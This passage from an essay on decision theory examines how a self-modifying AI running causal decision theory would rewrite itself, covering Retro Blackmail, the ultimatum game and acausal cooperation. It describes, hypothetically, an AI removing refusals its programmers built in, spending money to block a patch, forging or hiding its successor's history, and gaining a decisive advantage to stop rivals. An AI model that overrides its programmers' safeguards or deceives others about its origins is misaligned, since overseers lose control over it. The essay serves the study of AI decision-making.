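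The rival definition specifies only how the agent chooses a program. Son-of-CDT is whatever program would have the best causal consequences if the agent ran it, given the available hardware and the world the agent expects to meet. That program might not fit any short description. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, took this view in a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said that Son-of-CDT was a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, that CDT agents would tend to converge on. Cohen replied that it could be anything, depending on facts such as which adversaries the agent was likely to meet.

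A puzzle from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, appears to support Cohen. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so an agent disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem leaves with $1,000, and an agent disposed to two-box leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing which game is more likely.

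Suppose a CDT agent is about to rewrite itself and will then meet one of these two demons, neither of whom ever makes a mistake. A disposition to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb problem gains it $999,000 if it meets Newcomb's demon and costs it $1,000,000 if it meets the other demon. It should become a one-boxer only if the probability of meeting Newcomb's demon is above about 50.03%, so what it turns itself into depends on which demon it expects to meet.

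This counts against reading the slogan as "one-box whenever the scan came later". It counts less against the slogan itself, because an updateless logical decision theorist who was unsure which demon it would meet would make the same calculation. Arbital counts a problem as fair to functional decision theory if the outcome depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation, and Newcomb's Revenge meets that condition.

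The two definitions give different results when others respond to how the agent reasons. Suppose the agent expects to meet someone who pays a fortune to any program that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, and pays nothing to a program that makes the same choices for other reasons. If the fortune is large enough, the program with the best causal consequences is the alphabetical one, which follows neither a logical nor a causal decision theory. Or the agent might expect its most valuable trading partners to deal only with programs that run FDT in every case, including cases that began before the rewrite. It could then become a full FDT agent, because doing so would cause the partners to trade with it.

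The rival definition is therefore more accurate, but the slogan is a good approximation when others care only about what the agent does. Under either definition, a CDT agent has no reason to correct its behaviour towards the 6am predictor for the sake of what is in the box. It would do so only as a side effect of something else, such as winning over the trading partners.

### How much is proved

In the four-step case, CDT's recommendations follow from the payoffs by simple arithmetic. The general result has less support. Soares and Fallenstein argue for it in prose, without stating or proving a theorem. They imagine an agent that knows everything about its world and can evaluate every possible action, which they admit is impractical. A real AI would have to choose among the few successors it could think of, using estimates of what each would do.

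They also think that CDT is not fully specified. To apply it, someone has to draw a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single point that can be changed while its causes stay the same. But the action arises from many transistors, and the agent may be spread across several machines, so the agent's boundary can be unclear. An agent choosing its own program faces the same difficulty, since it has to decide which parts of the world its edit would change directly.

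The rival definition has one technical advantage over FDT. To choose its successor, a CDT agent only has to estimate what each program would cause. It never has to suppose that a fixed function returns a different output, a step FDT's inventors could not formalise. According to the slogan, the successor follows logical decision theory about later correlations, which does require that step. Nobody can prove the slogan right until someone specifies exactly what logical decision theory recommends.

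People who use the slogan tend to hedge it. Arbital introduces it with "in general we think". A commenter on *can you control the past* says that Son-of-CDT still neglects correlations that existed before the rewrite, but qualifies this with "insofar as we understand Son-of-CDT well enough to talk about its behavior".

The best-supported part of the account is nevertheless that the rewritten agent would ignore correlations that arose before the rewrite, since this assumes only that an edit cannot change what came before it. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a serious weakness because anyone who still has the agent's original source code can use it to set up a new Newcomb-like problem, such as a blackmail attempt, that counts as having begun before the rewrite.

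## Could other agents still exploit the rewritten AI?

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the weakness with a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who is good at predicting AI systems and has a reputation for honesty has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the AI pays $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

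In a milder version, Counterfactual Blackmail, she bases her prediction on the AI's current code. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. She can see this in its code, so she releases the virus. But if the agent learns in time that she is about to get its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse to pay. She will then see in the code that it won't pay, and she won't release the virus. The rewrite saves the agent $100 million, so the agent would pay up to that amount for the chance to make it.

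### Retro Blackmail

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from a copy of the agent's *original* code:

1. The researcher obtains the original code.
2. The agent, which knows what she is planning, gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher predicts whether the agent will pay, and releases the virus if she is confident that it will.
4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

The researcher knows that the agent will have a chance to rewrite itself, and she has to work out from its original code whether it will do so. If the original code were the kind that would rewrite itself to refuse, she would deduce this and give up.

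A CDT agent does not turn itself into a refuser. Let *q* be the agent's estimate of the probability that she will release the virus.

| | Loss if she releases the virus | Loss if she doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to refuse | $150 million | $0 | $150 million × *q* |
| Stay able to pay | $100 million | $0 | $100 million × *q* |

The researcher is reading the original code, which nothing the agent does now can change. Under CDT, *q* is therefore the same in both rows, and the rewrite costs the agent an extra $50 million × *q*, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays her $100 million, whereas an agent disposed to accept the rewrite would have lost nothing.

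Offering the rewrite earlier makes no difference, even if the agent gets the offer before the researcher has any code. Whenever she gets the original code, she will use it to predict what an agent started from that code would do. The real agent can reason that the rewrite won't help, whatever this imagined agent would do. If the imagined agent would choose to become a refuser, nobody will blackmail the real one, whatever it does. If the imagined agent would not, blackmail is coming and the real agent had better be able to pay. This is the same dominance argument used for taking both boxes, and it ignores that the real agent and the imagined one will decide alike.

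The agent may even spend money to stay vulnerable. Suppose its programmers are about to install the refusal as a patch, and the agent is certain that the researcher will release the virus (*q* = 1). By its calculation, the patch would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million, so it would pay any sum below $50 million to prevent the installation. If it paid $49 million, the figure Soares and Fallenstein give, it would lose $149 million in all and consider itself $1 million better off than with the patch. At *q* = ½, it would pay no more than $25 million. Soares and Fallenstein think *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal diagram.

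So the same agent would pay up to $100 million to become a refuser in Counterfactual Blackmail and up to $50 million to avoid becoming one in Retro Blackmail. People who consider only cases like Counterfactual Blackmail sometimes infer that CDT agents will behave like logical decision theorists, since they would commit to the same policies. A reader suggested this in the discussion under *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that an agent may act like a logical decision theorist when its commitment causes others to change their predictions, but not when its commitment has no such effect.

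The researcher doesn't have to predict perfectly. If she cared only about her average profit, she would release the virus whenever the chance of payment was above 60%, since she gains $100 million if the AI pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't. Her dislike of risk raises that threshold. An agent that always refuses loses $150 million each time she wrongly expects it to pay, but it still does better than an agent that always pays, as long as she makes that mistake less than two-thirds of the time.

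### If the researcher runs the code

Neal's argument about simulated choosers gives a causal decision theorist a partial defence if the researcher makes her prediction by running the original code in a simulation of the whole situation. As before, let *s* be the agent's probability that it is simulated, and suppose it cares about the real agent's money either way.

If it is the simulated agent, accepting the rewrite causes the researcher to hold back the virus, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs at most $50 million. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite whenever *s* is above one third. At *s* = ½, the agent becomes a refuser and the blackmail fails.

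The defence does not work against a researcher who analyses the code without running it, as a mathematician might prove what a program will output. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a version of CDT that might go further. It chooses between policies and treats predictors and simulations of the agent as centrally relevant to the choice. Choosing between policies alone would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless version of CDT and find that it refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the agent's present policy does not affect the researcher's prediction. If Barnett's version does better, it must be because of how it treats the researcher's model of the agent.

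### The ultimatum game

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary bargaining would expose the same weakness. In his 2018 exchange with Cohen, he used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of $10 and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. When both players follow CDT and know it, the proposer can offer one cent, and the responder will take it because a cent is better than nothing.

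Now suppose the responder is a logical decision theorist whose behaviour the proposer can predict. The responder considers what offer each possible policy would bring. If the responder will predictably refuse anything below $9.99, a CDT proposer calculates that a lower offer would earn it nothing and an offer of $9.99 would leave it one cent, so it offers $9.99. Cohen accepted this part of the argument in a later essay, agreeing that other agents can bully a CDT agent and that a competent responder that could credibly commit, perhaps by revealing its source code, would commit to exactly this demand.

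The proposer's obvious defence is to build a successor that never offers more than $5. The table shows how much each kind of successor would keep.

| | Responder insists on $9.99 | Responder would settle for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor that meets the responder's demand | $0.01 | $5 |
| Successor that never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

The stubborn successor is worth building only if building it would cause the responder to settle for $5. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT proposer will not expect this. The responder has already simulated the proposer's reasoning and found that the proposer gives in, so it will ignore anything the proposer builds to look tougher. The proposer doesn't think its own reasoning controls what the responder concludes, so it treats the demand for $9.99 as a fixed fact. It then builds the successor that gives in, to get the extra cent. Yudkowsky concludes that CDT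 agents pass this weakness on to everything they build.

Cohen asked about an AI that could rewrite itself freely before any other advanced AI existed. Surely, he suggested, it could make itself unexploitable before an adversary came along. The usual account of Son-of-CDT seems to support him. If someone builds the responder later, and the responder sets its demand by reading the successor's code, then the code causally affects the demand. A CDT agent would therefore make its successor stubborn.

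Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires a responder that considers the agent that built the successor as well as the successor itself. The responder must also be willing to turn down $5 from a successor that will not offer more, because that willingness leads the builder to make a successor that gives in. Whether a responder could hold to this policy depends partly on who commits first. Yudkowsky thought that CDT agents and their creations lose every such contest. He argued this informally and did not prove that logical decision theory recommends demanding $9.99.

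He thought the first advanced AI could still plausibly follow CDT if it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely modify itself. In his view, this AI should perform some limited task that would keep the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as having an AI carry out what humanity would want on reflection.

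Even for the limited AI, he wanted the programmers to understand logical decision theory, so that they would know which restrictions kept the AI safe. He compared this to choosing a method of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood a sophisticated method and chose a simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not a programmer who chose the simpler method because they couldn't understand anything better.

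### Who counts as offspring?

Cohen's main objection is that the responder has no workable way to identify its victims. A CDT agent can bring other agents into existence in countless ways. It can overwrite its own program, for instance, or start a new one on a computer on the other side of the world. If the responder would deal fairly with any kind of agent that the CDT agent is able to create, Cohen argues, then that is the kind it will create. To catch all of a CDT agent's offspring, the responder needs a rule with no exceptions of this sort, and Cohen considers three candidates:

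- **Everyone who came later.** The responder could bully every agent that came into existence after the first causal decision theorist. But there have been human causal decision theorists for some time, so it would have to bully everyone.
- **Agents with similar goals.** It could bully only later agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier causal decision theorist. Since some humans have been causal decision theorists, no AI with humanlike goals could escape, whatever decision theory it used.
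- **Agents made on purpose.** It could bully any agent that a causal decision theorist deliberately made, any agent that this agent deliberately made, and so on down the line. (If the rule stopped after one generation, a CDT agent could build a go-between and have it build the real successor.) But some of the people whose work leads to advanced AI probably reason causally, or once did, or had parents who did. Their AI would be a victim too.

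In the 2018 exchange, Cohen asked whether an AI that followed logical decision theory perfectly would be offered one cent because its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. He found it hard to believe that competent agents would bully everybody, so he doubted that they would bully Son-of-CDT.

Yudkowsky's reply that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm doesn't answer this objection, because a CDT agent that expected one algorithm to do badly could write a different one.

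The responder might do better to ignore ancestry and ask whether its opponent's builder foresaw the demand for $9.99 and designed the opponent to give in *for that reason*. A superintelligent CDT agent that predicted the responder accurately would have done so, but human engineers who had never thought about the responder would not, even if they all reasoned causally. Their AI might happen to refuse the demand, and then the responder would earn nothing. This test separates a CDT agent's successors from AIs that causal reasoners happened to build, which none of Cohen's three rules can do. But to apply it, the responder has to reconstruct how the builder reasoned, possibly long after the builder has ceased to exist. Cohen's objection shows how much the responder would need to know, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

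The blackmailer in Retro Blackmail doesn't need such a rule. She has one target in mind, and she has its original code. If she can predict that the target will pay, she doesn't care who built it or what else they might have built.

### Is the bullying unfair?

Cohen also argues that bullying an agent because of its ancestry is unfair by the FDT inventors' own standard. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

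They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on the agent's action, yet an FDT agent will always be punished, while a CDT agent might not be.

Cohen's complaint doesn't depend on such subtleties. Two AIs could have identical code even if a CDT agent built only one of them. If the responder would take $5 from one and refuse the same offer from the other, the difference is due to their history, not to anything they do. Researchers who set aside problems that penalise FDT agents for being FDT agents should, by the same standard, set this one aside. Cohen puts little weight on the point because he is sceptical of research that ignores unfair problems.

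He is right to put little weight on it. The AI still loses $9.99 of every $10, even though the game is unfair. Also, the only unfair part is the responder's threat to refuse a fair offer. If the threat works, the successor offers $9.99, and the responder accepts it as it would from anyone.

Retro Blackmail is fair by this standard because the researcher leaves alone every agent she expects to refuse, whatever its decision theory and whoever built it. The CDT agent could become such an agent but chooses not to.

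### Hiding where it came from

In the same discussion, Linda Linsefors asked how the logical decision theorist would know the successor's history. The successor could trick the theorist into believing that the successor had always followed logical decision theory, or could leave the theorist unsure. Linsefors argued that if the successor also made the right changes to its own code, it would not be exploitable.

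Suppose the responder meets many proposers whose origins it cannot trace. A share *h* of them were built by CDT agents that foresaw the responder's policy and designed them to give in to it. The rest never offer more than $5. Insisting on $9.99 earns the responder $9.99 × *h* on average, while settling for $5 earns it $5 every time, so insisting is better only if *h* is above about 50.05%. A CDT agent's successor would therefore be fairly safe if the responder could not tell it apart from other proposers and more than half of them refused to offer more than $5.

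A CDT agent has good reason to hide its successor's origin, because doing so would cause the responder to demand less. This may fail, because agents that had always followed logical decision theory could open their records to prove it, and the responder might then suspect any agent that kept its records closed. Similarly, if Alice always shows her low cards, Bob infers that she has a high card when she doesn't show it. To avoid suspicion, the successor would have to forge a history as well as hide its real one.

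Hiding is less useful in Retro Blackmail because the researcher starts from the original code. The agent would have to make her doubt that the wealthy AI she might blackmail ever ran that code. If she doubted it enough, she would not risk her own $150 million. A CDT agent would also see reason to guard its original code, or delete every copy before she could get one, since that would affect what she could predict. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, though, she already has the code and knows which AI it belongs to.

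### An AI too powerful to blackmail

Cohen also replied in 2018 that if the CDT agent were the first advanced AI and nothing limited its abilities, it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and prevent anyone from ever building a rival. Even if its abilities were limited, he said, people could count its creation as a success only if it could prevent such rivals. Once they knew how to build an AI that could do this, a better decision theory would add nothing. Cohen considered this reply sufficient by itself but acknowledged that relying on it would mean conceding much of the argument about exploitation.

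This reply applies to Retro Blackmail. An AI that can stop anyone from releasing a virus doesn't need to decide whether to pay. But it has to gain that ability first, and someone at the company that built it could have its original code from the day it started running.

### What the programmers can do

Cohen proposes building an aligned AI that follows CDT and letting it choose its own replacement. He argues that if the programmers' choice of code affects the world only through the AI's actions, they can do no better than to write a CDT agent. If the code also has other effects, for instance because somebody reads it, the best program depends on the details of the world. A CDT agent can investigate those details after it starts running and replace itself with whichever program would have the best consequences.

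Retro Blackmail exposes a gap in this plan. The researcher reads the programmers' original code rather than the code the AI later chose, so the AI has no reason to add a refusal to pay when it rewrites itself. The programmers, however, act before the original code exists. If they write a refusal into it, the researcher will see it and not release the virus. Even a programmer who reasons causally can see that this saves the AI $100 million.

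The programmers would have to protect the refusal from the AI's own editing. An AI that used CDT to decide about changes to its code would judge that removing the refusal could save it $50 million and could never cost it anything. The researcher would foresee the removal and release the virus. The AI must therefore be unable to remove the refusal, or have no wish to. Omohundro's example of the AI that works around its own nausea suggests that forbidding the change might not hold for long. An AI with no wish to remove the refusal would not be following CDT on this question, even when the programmers first switched it on.

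A built-in refusal also covers only the kind of threat the programmers anticipated. To cover every such case, they would need something like a complete logical decision theory, which nobody has managed to formalise. And if a blackmailer made her prediction by studying the programmers before they wrote any code, CDT would recommend the same choice to them as to the AI, and they would leave the refusal out.

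## How much would a partly corrected AI lose?

An AI that ignores correlations older than its rewrite may also miss out on gains from agents it will never meet, whereas blackmailers and hard bargainers can take something only from an AI they come into contact with. It would not take part in acausal cooperation, which is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other but whose decisions are correlated. When Cohen proposed building an aligned CDT agent and letting it choose its own replacement, a commenter objected that most of the value people could create may depend on such cooperation, in which case the loss could be catastrophic.

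### Cooperation without contact

The idea comes from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a version with 20 players, who each receive a letter saying that they all reason alike. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. The players can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money.

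Answering D earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, so a causal decision theorist answers D. If everyone does this, each player gets $5, but if everyone answers C, each gets $38. Hofstadter argued that people who reason alike will reach the same answer, so they should answer C. He called this superrationality. (When he tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them defected.)

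Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe. In one popular cosmological model, space is infinite, so there are probably civilisations too far apart to ever affect each other. Some of their members presumably think about decisions in similar ways but want different things. Suppose an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. It can do 1 more unit of good for its own cause, or 100 units for distant agents who value art and science. Far away, an agent that values art lives in a world with plenty of art and much suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike and each serves the other's cause, both get much more of what they want.

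A CDT agent in either position would pursue its own goal, since helping the other agent would not cause that agent to help in return. Rewriting itself would make no difference, because the edit could not affect the distant agent's choice, and its successors would also decline to help agents beyond their causal influence. The agent and its successors could gain only if cooperators elsewhere happened to serve a goal they shared.

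Oesterheld allows one partial exception. According to the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, which creates near-copies of the AI. A CDT agent would commit to cooperating with the near-copies that split off after its rewrite. But an AI that protects its goals will share them with most of these near-copies, so they will have little to trade.

### How large are the gains?

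Oesterheld works out a simple case in which *n* agents all make the same choice. Each can produce *b*(own) units of value for itself, or *b*(other) units for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If they all serve themselves, each gets *b*(own). If they all help, there are *n* helpers, and each of them picks any given agent with probability *k*/*n*. Each agent therefore expects

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*(other) = *k* × *b*(other)

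Helping is better whenever this is more than *b*(own). If each agent can either gain 1 unit for itself or give 100 units to one other agent, a group of CDT agents misses out on 99% of what it could have had. If agents can help others only 10% more efficiently than themselves, the group misses out on about 9%.

This result does not depend on the number of agents, so a larger universe does not by itself mean that CDT agents lose a larger share. The number of agents matters when the correlations are weak. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with a given agent, and that its cooperation makes each of the rest only 1% more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, we should still expect 10 million more of them to cooperate when it does.

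But a large universe also multiplies the losses. Some of those 10 million agents will share the AI's goals, and when they help strangers they do less for the AI's cause. So the benefit of cooperating depends on how strongly the AI correlates with agents with other goals, compared with agents that share its goals. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and each can do 100 times as much for the other's cause as for its own. If the AI correlates equally with both, its cause gains 100 units for every unit it gives up. If its correlation with the agents with other goals is a tenth as strong, its cause gains 10 units. If it is a hundredth as strong, its cause gains 1 unit, which only equals the loss, so cooperating achieves nothing.

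Nobody knows how to calculate this ratio. Finnveden guesses in *Implications of ECL* that it is at least 10% for humans. (ECL, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a later name for Oesterheld's idea.) DiGiovanni (2025) thinks in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too.

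Jim explains in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* why the ratio might be low. For two agents' choices to correlate, the agents must not only have compatible decision theories but also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even the same person on two different days may not meet these conditions, because her mood, or who tells her something, can change what she concludes. The agents whose choices do correlate with hers will then mostly share her values, or have values she cannot predict. If she tries to help them anyway, she will probably just give her resources away.

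Jim's argument is about humans, whose reasoning is messy. A superintelligence might reason more consistently, and Oesterheld expects it to be much better at working out what other civilisations want. He also points out that agents with all kinds of goals can use the same decision theory, but that meets only the first of Jim's conditions.

The few numerical estimates are guesses. Oesterheld has said in conversation that acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 the resources of everyone in his position who shares his values. If the same were true of an AI, ignoring ECL would be like losing between a third and four-fifths of its resources. Christiano guessed that answering all the open questions about ECL would be worth 5 to 10% as much as answering all those about alignment, though he later thought some of the figures behind this guess were too low. Researchers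 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this work, but ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

### What the AI would have to want

An AI can gain from distant cooperation only if it cares what happens in distant places. An AI whose only goal is to keep a power station running loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the universe. An AI with what Finnveden calls universe-wide values loses the most. Someone with such values would judge her actions mainly by their impact on regions beyond her physical reach, if that impact could be large enough.

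For the AI to lose distant agents' help by using CDT, those agents must also be able to provide what it wants. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who care only about members of their own species and whose bodies could not exist under the physical laws of our universe. Nobody here could do anything for them, however willing to cooperate. Similarly, if an AI served people who cared only about the inhabitants of Earth, distant agents could not help those people, so the AI would not lose any help by using CDT.

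If the universe is infinite, it may be unclear how to measure the loss. If infinitely many agents receive $1 each, their total is infinite, and by ordinary arithmetic it is no smaller than if they received $100 each. This is a general problem in ethics. Oesterheld does not offer a solution, but he expects that one would preserve most conclusions drawn from finite cases.

### Can a choice here affect what happens there?

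Cohen agreed with the commenter that a CDT agent would do nothing for places beyond its causal reach, except by accident, but he thought the same was true of everyone. He argued that people can choose what to do and can rewrite an AI, but a rewrite only changes which algorithm the machine runs. What any given algorithm outputs is a mathematical fact that people can't change. He asked which axioms the commenter hoped to change, and thought even 0.1% of AI safety resources seemed high for studying whether people can change mathematics.

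The commenter replied that Cohen would then have to defect against his own twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cohen said he would defect. He said he would rather be someone who cooperated, but only in the sense that he would rather play against a cooperator. He would likewise rather be a bad person if he were going to meet someone who would destroy the world if Cohen were good.

The commenter accepted that nobody can change mathematics but would cooperate anyway, and compared Cohen's argument to that of a man who says the future is already fixed and walks off a cliff. CDT also requires considering what would happen if an agent did something it will not in fact do. If physics is deterministic, that is as impossible as a fixed function returning a different output. Cohen answered that imagining a different act is much less of a fiction, because what he does affects the world but not mathematics.

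In a version of the twin case from *can you control the past*, two identical deterministic AIs are far apart, and each can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. Each ends up with $1,000 if their shared program follows CDT and $1 million if it cooperates. Cohen's argument doesn't remove this $999,000 gap, but Cohen disputes whether either AI could have done anything about it. If we count only what an AI's choice causes, an AI that cooperates with distant strangers loses, because it neglects its own goals and its cooperation brings nothing back.

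Programmers who are unsure which accounting is right still have to decide what to build. Suppose cooperating produces 100 units of value if correlations count and nothing if they don't, while refusing produces 1 unit either way. Cooperating then has the higher expected value if the programmers think there is more than a 1% chance that correlations count. Oesterheld cites an argument by Johannes Treutlein that in a large enough universe the non-causal theories dominate any such calculation. But the calculation assumes that a unit of value under one theory is worth the same as a unit under the other. It also depends on the gains being large, which DiGiovanni and Jim doubt.

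### An AI with no rivals

Cohen also argued that the first advanced AI could avoid exploitation by stopping anyone from building a rival. He put the chance that an aligned superintelligent CDT agent would lead to an "existential win" at over 99%. The loss would be as small as this estimate suggests only if the AI were far ahead of everyone else and nobody exploited it before it secured its position.

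The AI must also have no alien rivals. Finnveden roughly estimates that aliens would eventually reach about two thirds of the space that a civilisation from Earth could reach before them. An AI that spread that far would probably have alien neighbours, and it could not have stopped them from building AIs of their own. Whether those AIs could bully it would depend on how much they could infer about its origins. An AI that stayed near Earth would have less to fear from them.

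A decisive advantage does not recover the gains from acausal cooperation, because the other agents are out of reach however powerful the AI becomes. It could even make the loss permanent. If a CDT agent's successor controls everything that people might otherwise have used to cooperate with distant civilisations, and nobody can replace it, then nobody on Earth will ever cooperate with them.

Cohen wanted to make sure first that AI does not destroy the real world, and only then think about places beyond its influence. The commenter did not see why a CDT agent would be better at avoiding catastrophe than an FDT agent. Cohen thought an aligned FDT agent would probably be fine too, but nobody had fully defined one. If waiting for a definition made extinction more likely, the delay could do more harm than CDT's flaw, even in the eyes of someone who cares a great deal about distant cooperation.

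### An AI with a limited task

Yudkowsky would accept CDT in a first advanced AI only if it had one limited task, thought only about what was nearby and probable, and could not freely modify itself. These restrictions limit the losses because the AI would not deal with distant civilisations or respond to far-fetched threats, and could not freely rewrite itself to remove the restrictions. It also could not correct its own decision theory, so this is an argument for preventing self-modification rather than relying on it. By contrast, an AI meant to carry out what humanity would want on reflection might have to bargain with other superintelligences and decide what to do with distant parts of the universe, where a flawed decision theory could cause the largest losses.

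The long-run loss from using a limited CDT agent depends on what people can do after it finishes its task. If they can still choose a different decision theory for later AIs, they have only postponed cooperation with distant civilisations. Finnveden expects future decision-makers to be better placed to cooperate, because they will know more about what other civilisations value. But waiting may also lose opportunities. Under EDT, an agent can influence only what it has not yet learned about, so a civilisation that learns what distant agents have done before it tries to cooperate may no longer be able to influence them.

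## Is a theory that recommends its own replacement mistaken?

An AI that stops at Son-of-CDT has left a flaw uncorrected only if CDT is flawed. Critics of CDT think that a theory must be wrong if it recommends that people stop using it. Some causal decision theorists agree that CDT recommends this, but see nothing wrong with that.

### The argument from instability

The critics' argument has two premises:

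1. The correct decision theory would recommend its own use.
2. CDT does not recommend its own use.

If both are true, CDT is not the correct decision theory.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so a decision theory can be applied to it. For some series, a theory may recommend one of its rivals. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this into a precise test. He defines a strategy as a list of what to do in every possible decision problem. A theory recommends itself to someone with given beliefs and desires if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the theory ranks highest.

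No theory could pass this test for everyone. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. "Always bet on heads" would serve her better than any sensible theory, but only because of her bad memory. Meacham therefore considers only people who will remember what they learn, keep wanting the same things and almost certainly stick to the theory.

CDT fails the test even for them, and Meacham's example doesn't involve a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which costs her 10. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many others, so under CDT she takes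 it. The same goes for every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. A strategy of taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping would have been worth almost 1, and CDT ranks it far higher. (EDT gives Eve the same bad advice if her choices are independent of each other.)

The second premise is therefore true of Eve, but it needs a qualification for an AI that can rewrite itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself. If she could commit in advance to stopping after some number of pieces, CDT would recommend doing so. Meacham shows that, on this view, CDT recommends itself to agents who can bind themselves. A self-modifying AI can bind itself, and its rewrite is one of the acts CDT recommends.

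Meacham thinks this is a bad excuse for CDT and shows that it covers only some cases. If a predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent cannot commit itself before the prediction, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The AI that rewrites itself at 7am has the same problem, because the predictor scanned it at 6am.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise partly by reserving the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory of choice endorses. In their view, a theory that advises people to change their way of deciding as soon as possible deserves credit for exposing its own flaws, but is not a strong candidate for the correct theory. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, disagree and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

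Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Arntzenius (2007) in support of the second premise, but the complaint he treats as serious in *No Regrets* is about a different kind of instability, which can arise within a single decision. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pushing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is one, so under CDT pushing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and he decides to push. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would push are psychopaths. Once he is sure that he will push, pushing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and he regrets his decision before he has acted on it.

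Arntzenius repairs CDT by having Johnny adjust his confidence gradually until the two options look equally good, which happens when he is roughly 10% confident that he will push. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that CDT already handles such cases correctly if the agent takes in all available information before making a binding choice. He also disagrees with Arntzenius about how much foreseeable regret matters. Neither proposal affects the argument from self-recommendation, because CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem however sure the agent is that she will take them.

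### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers raise a simpler objection by asking causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He endorses Allan Gibbard and William Harper's earlier moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich.

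It might seem that both sides could accept this moral, whatever they think rationality is. Lewis shows that evidential decision theorists can consistently deny it. Suppose that the predictor announces a new policy of leaving the million only for people who, he predicts, will make the choice that EDT counts as irrational:

- **If that choice is one-boxing**, he rewards one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
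- **If it is two-boxing**, he rewards two-boxers, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- **If EDT ranks the two equally**, he never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so EDT doesn't rank them equally after all.

Each case contradicts itself, so the new policy is impossible. A predictor can reliably reward choices that are irrational under CDT, but it can reliably reward choices that are irrational under EDT only if the reward comes as a surprise. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently cite their riches as proof that they are right and two-boxers can consistently reject that proof.

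Other causal decision theorists tried to turn the objection against EDT. Gibbard and Harper used the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which followers of EDT also take both boxes and end up poor. Arntzenius used bets on baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor, Mary, whether she will win it. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if she is going to lose, it costs less. Under EDT she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

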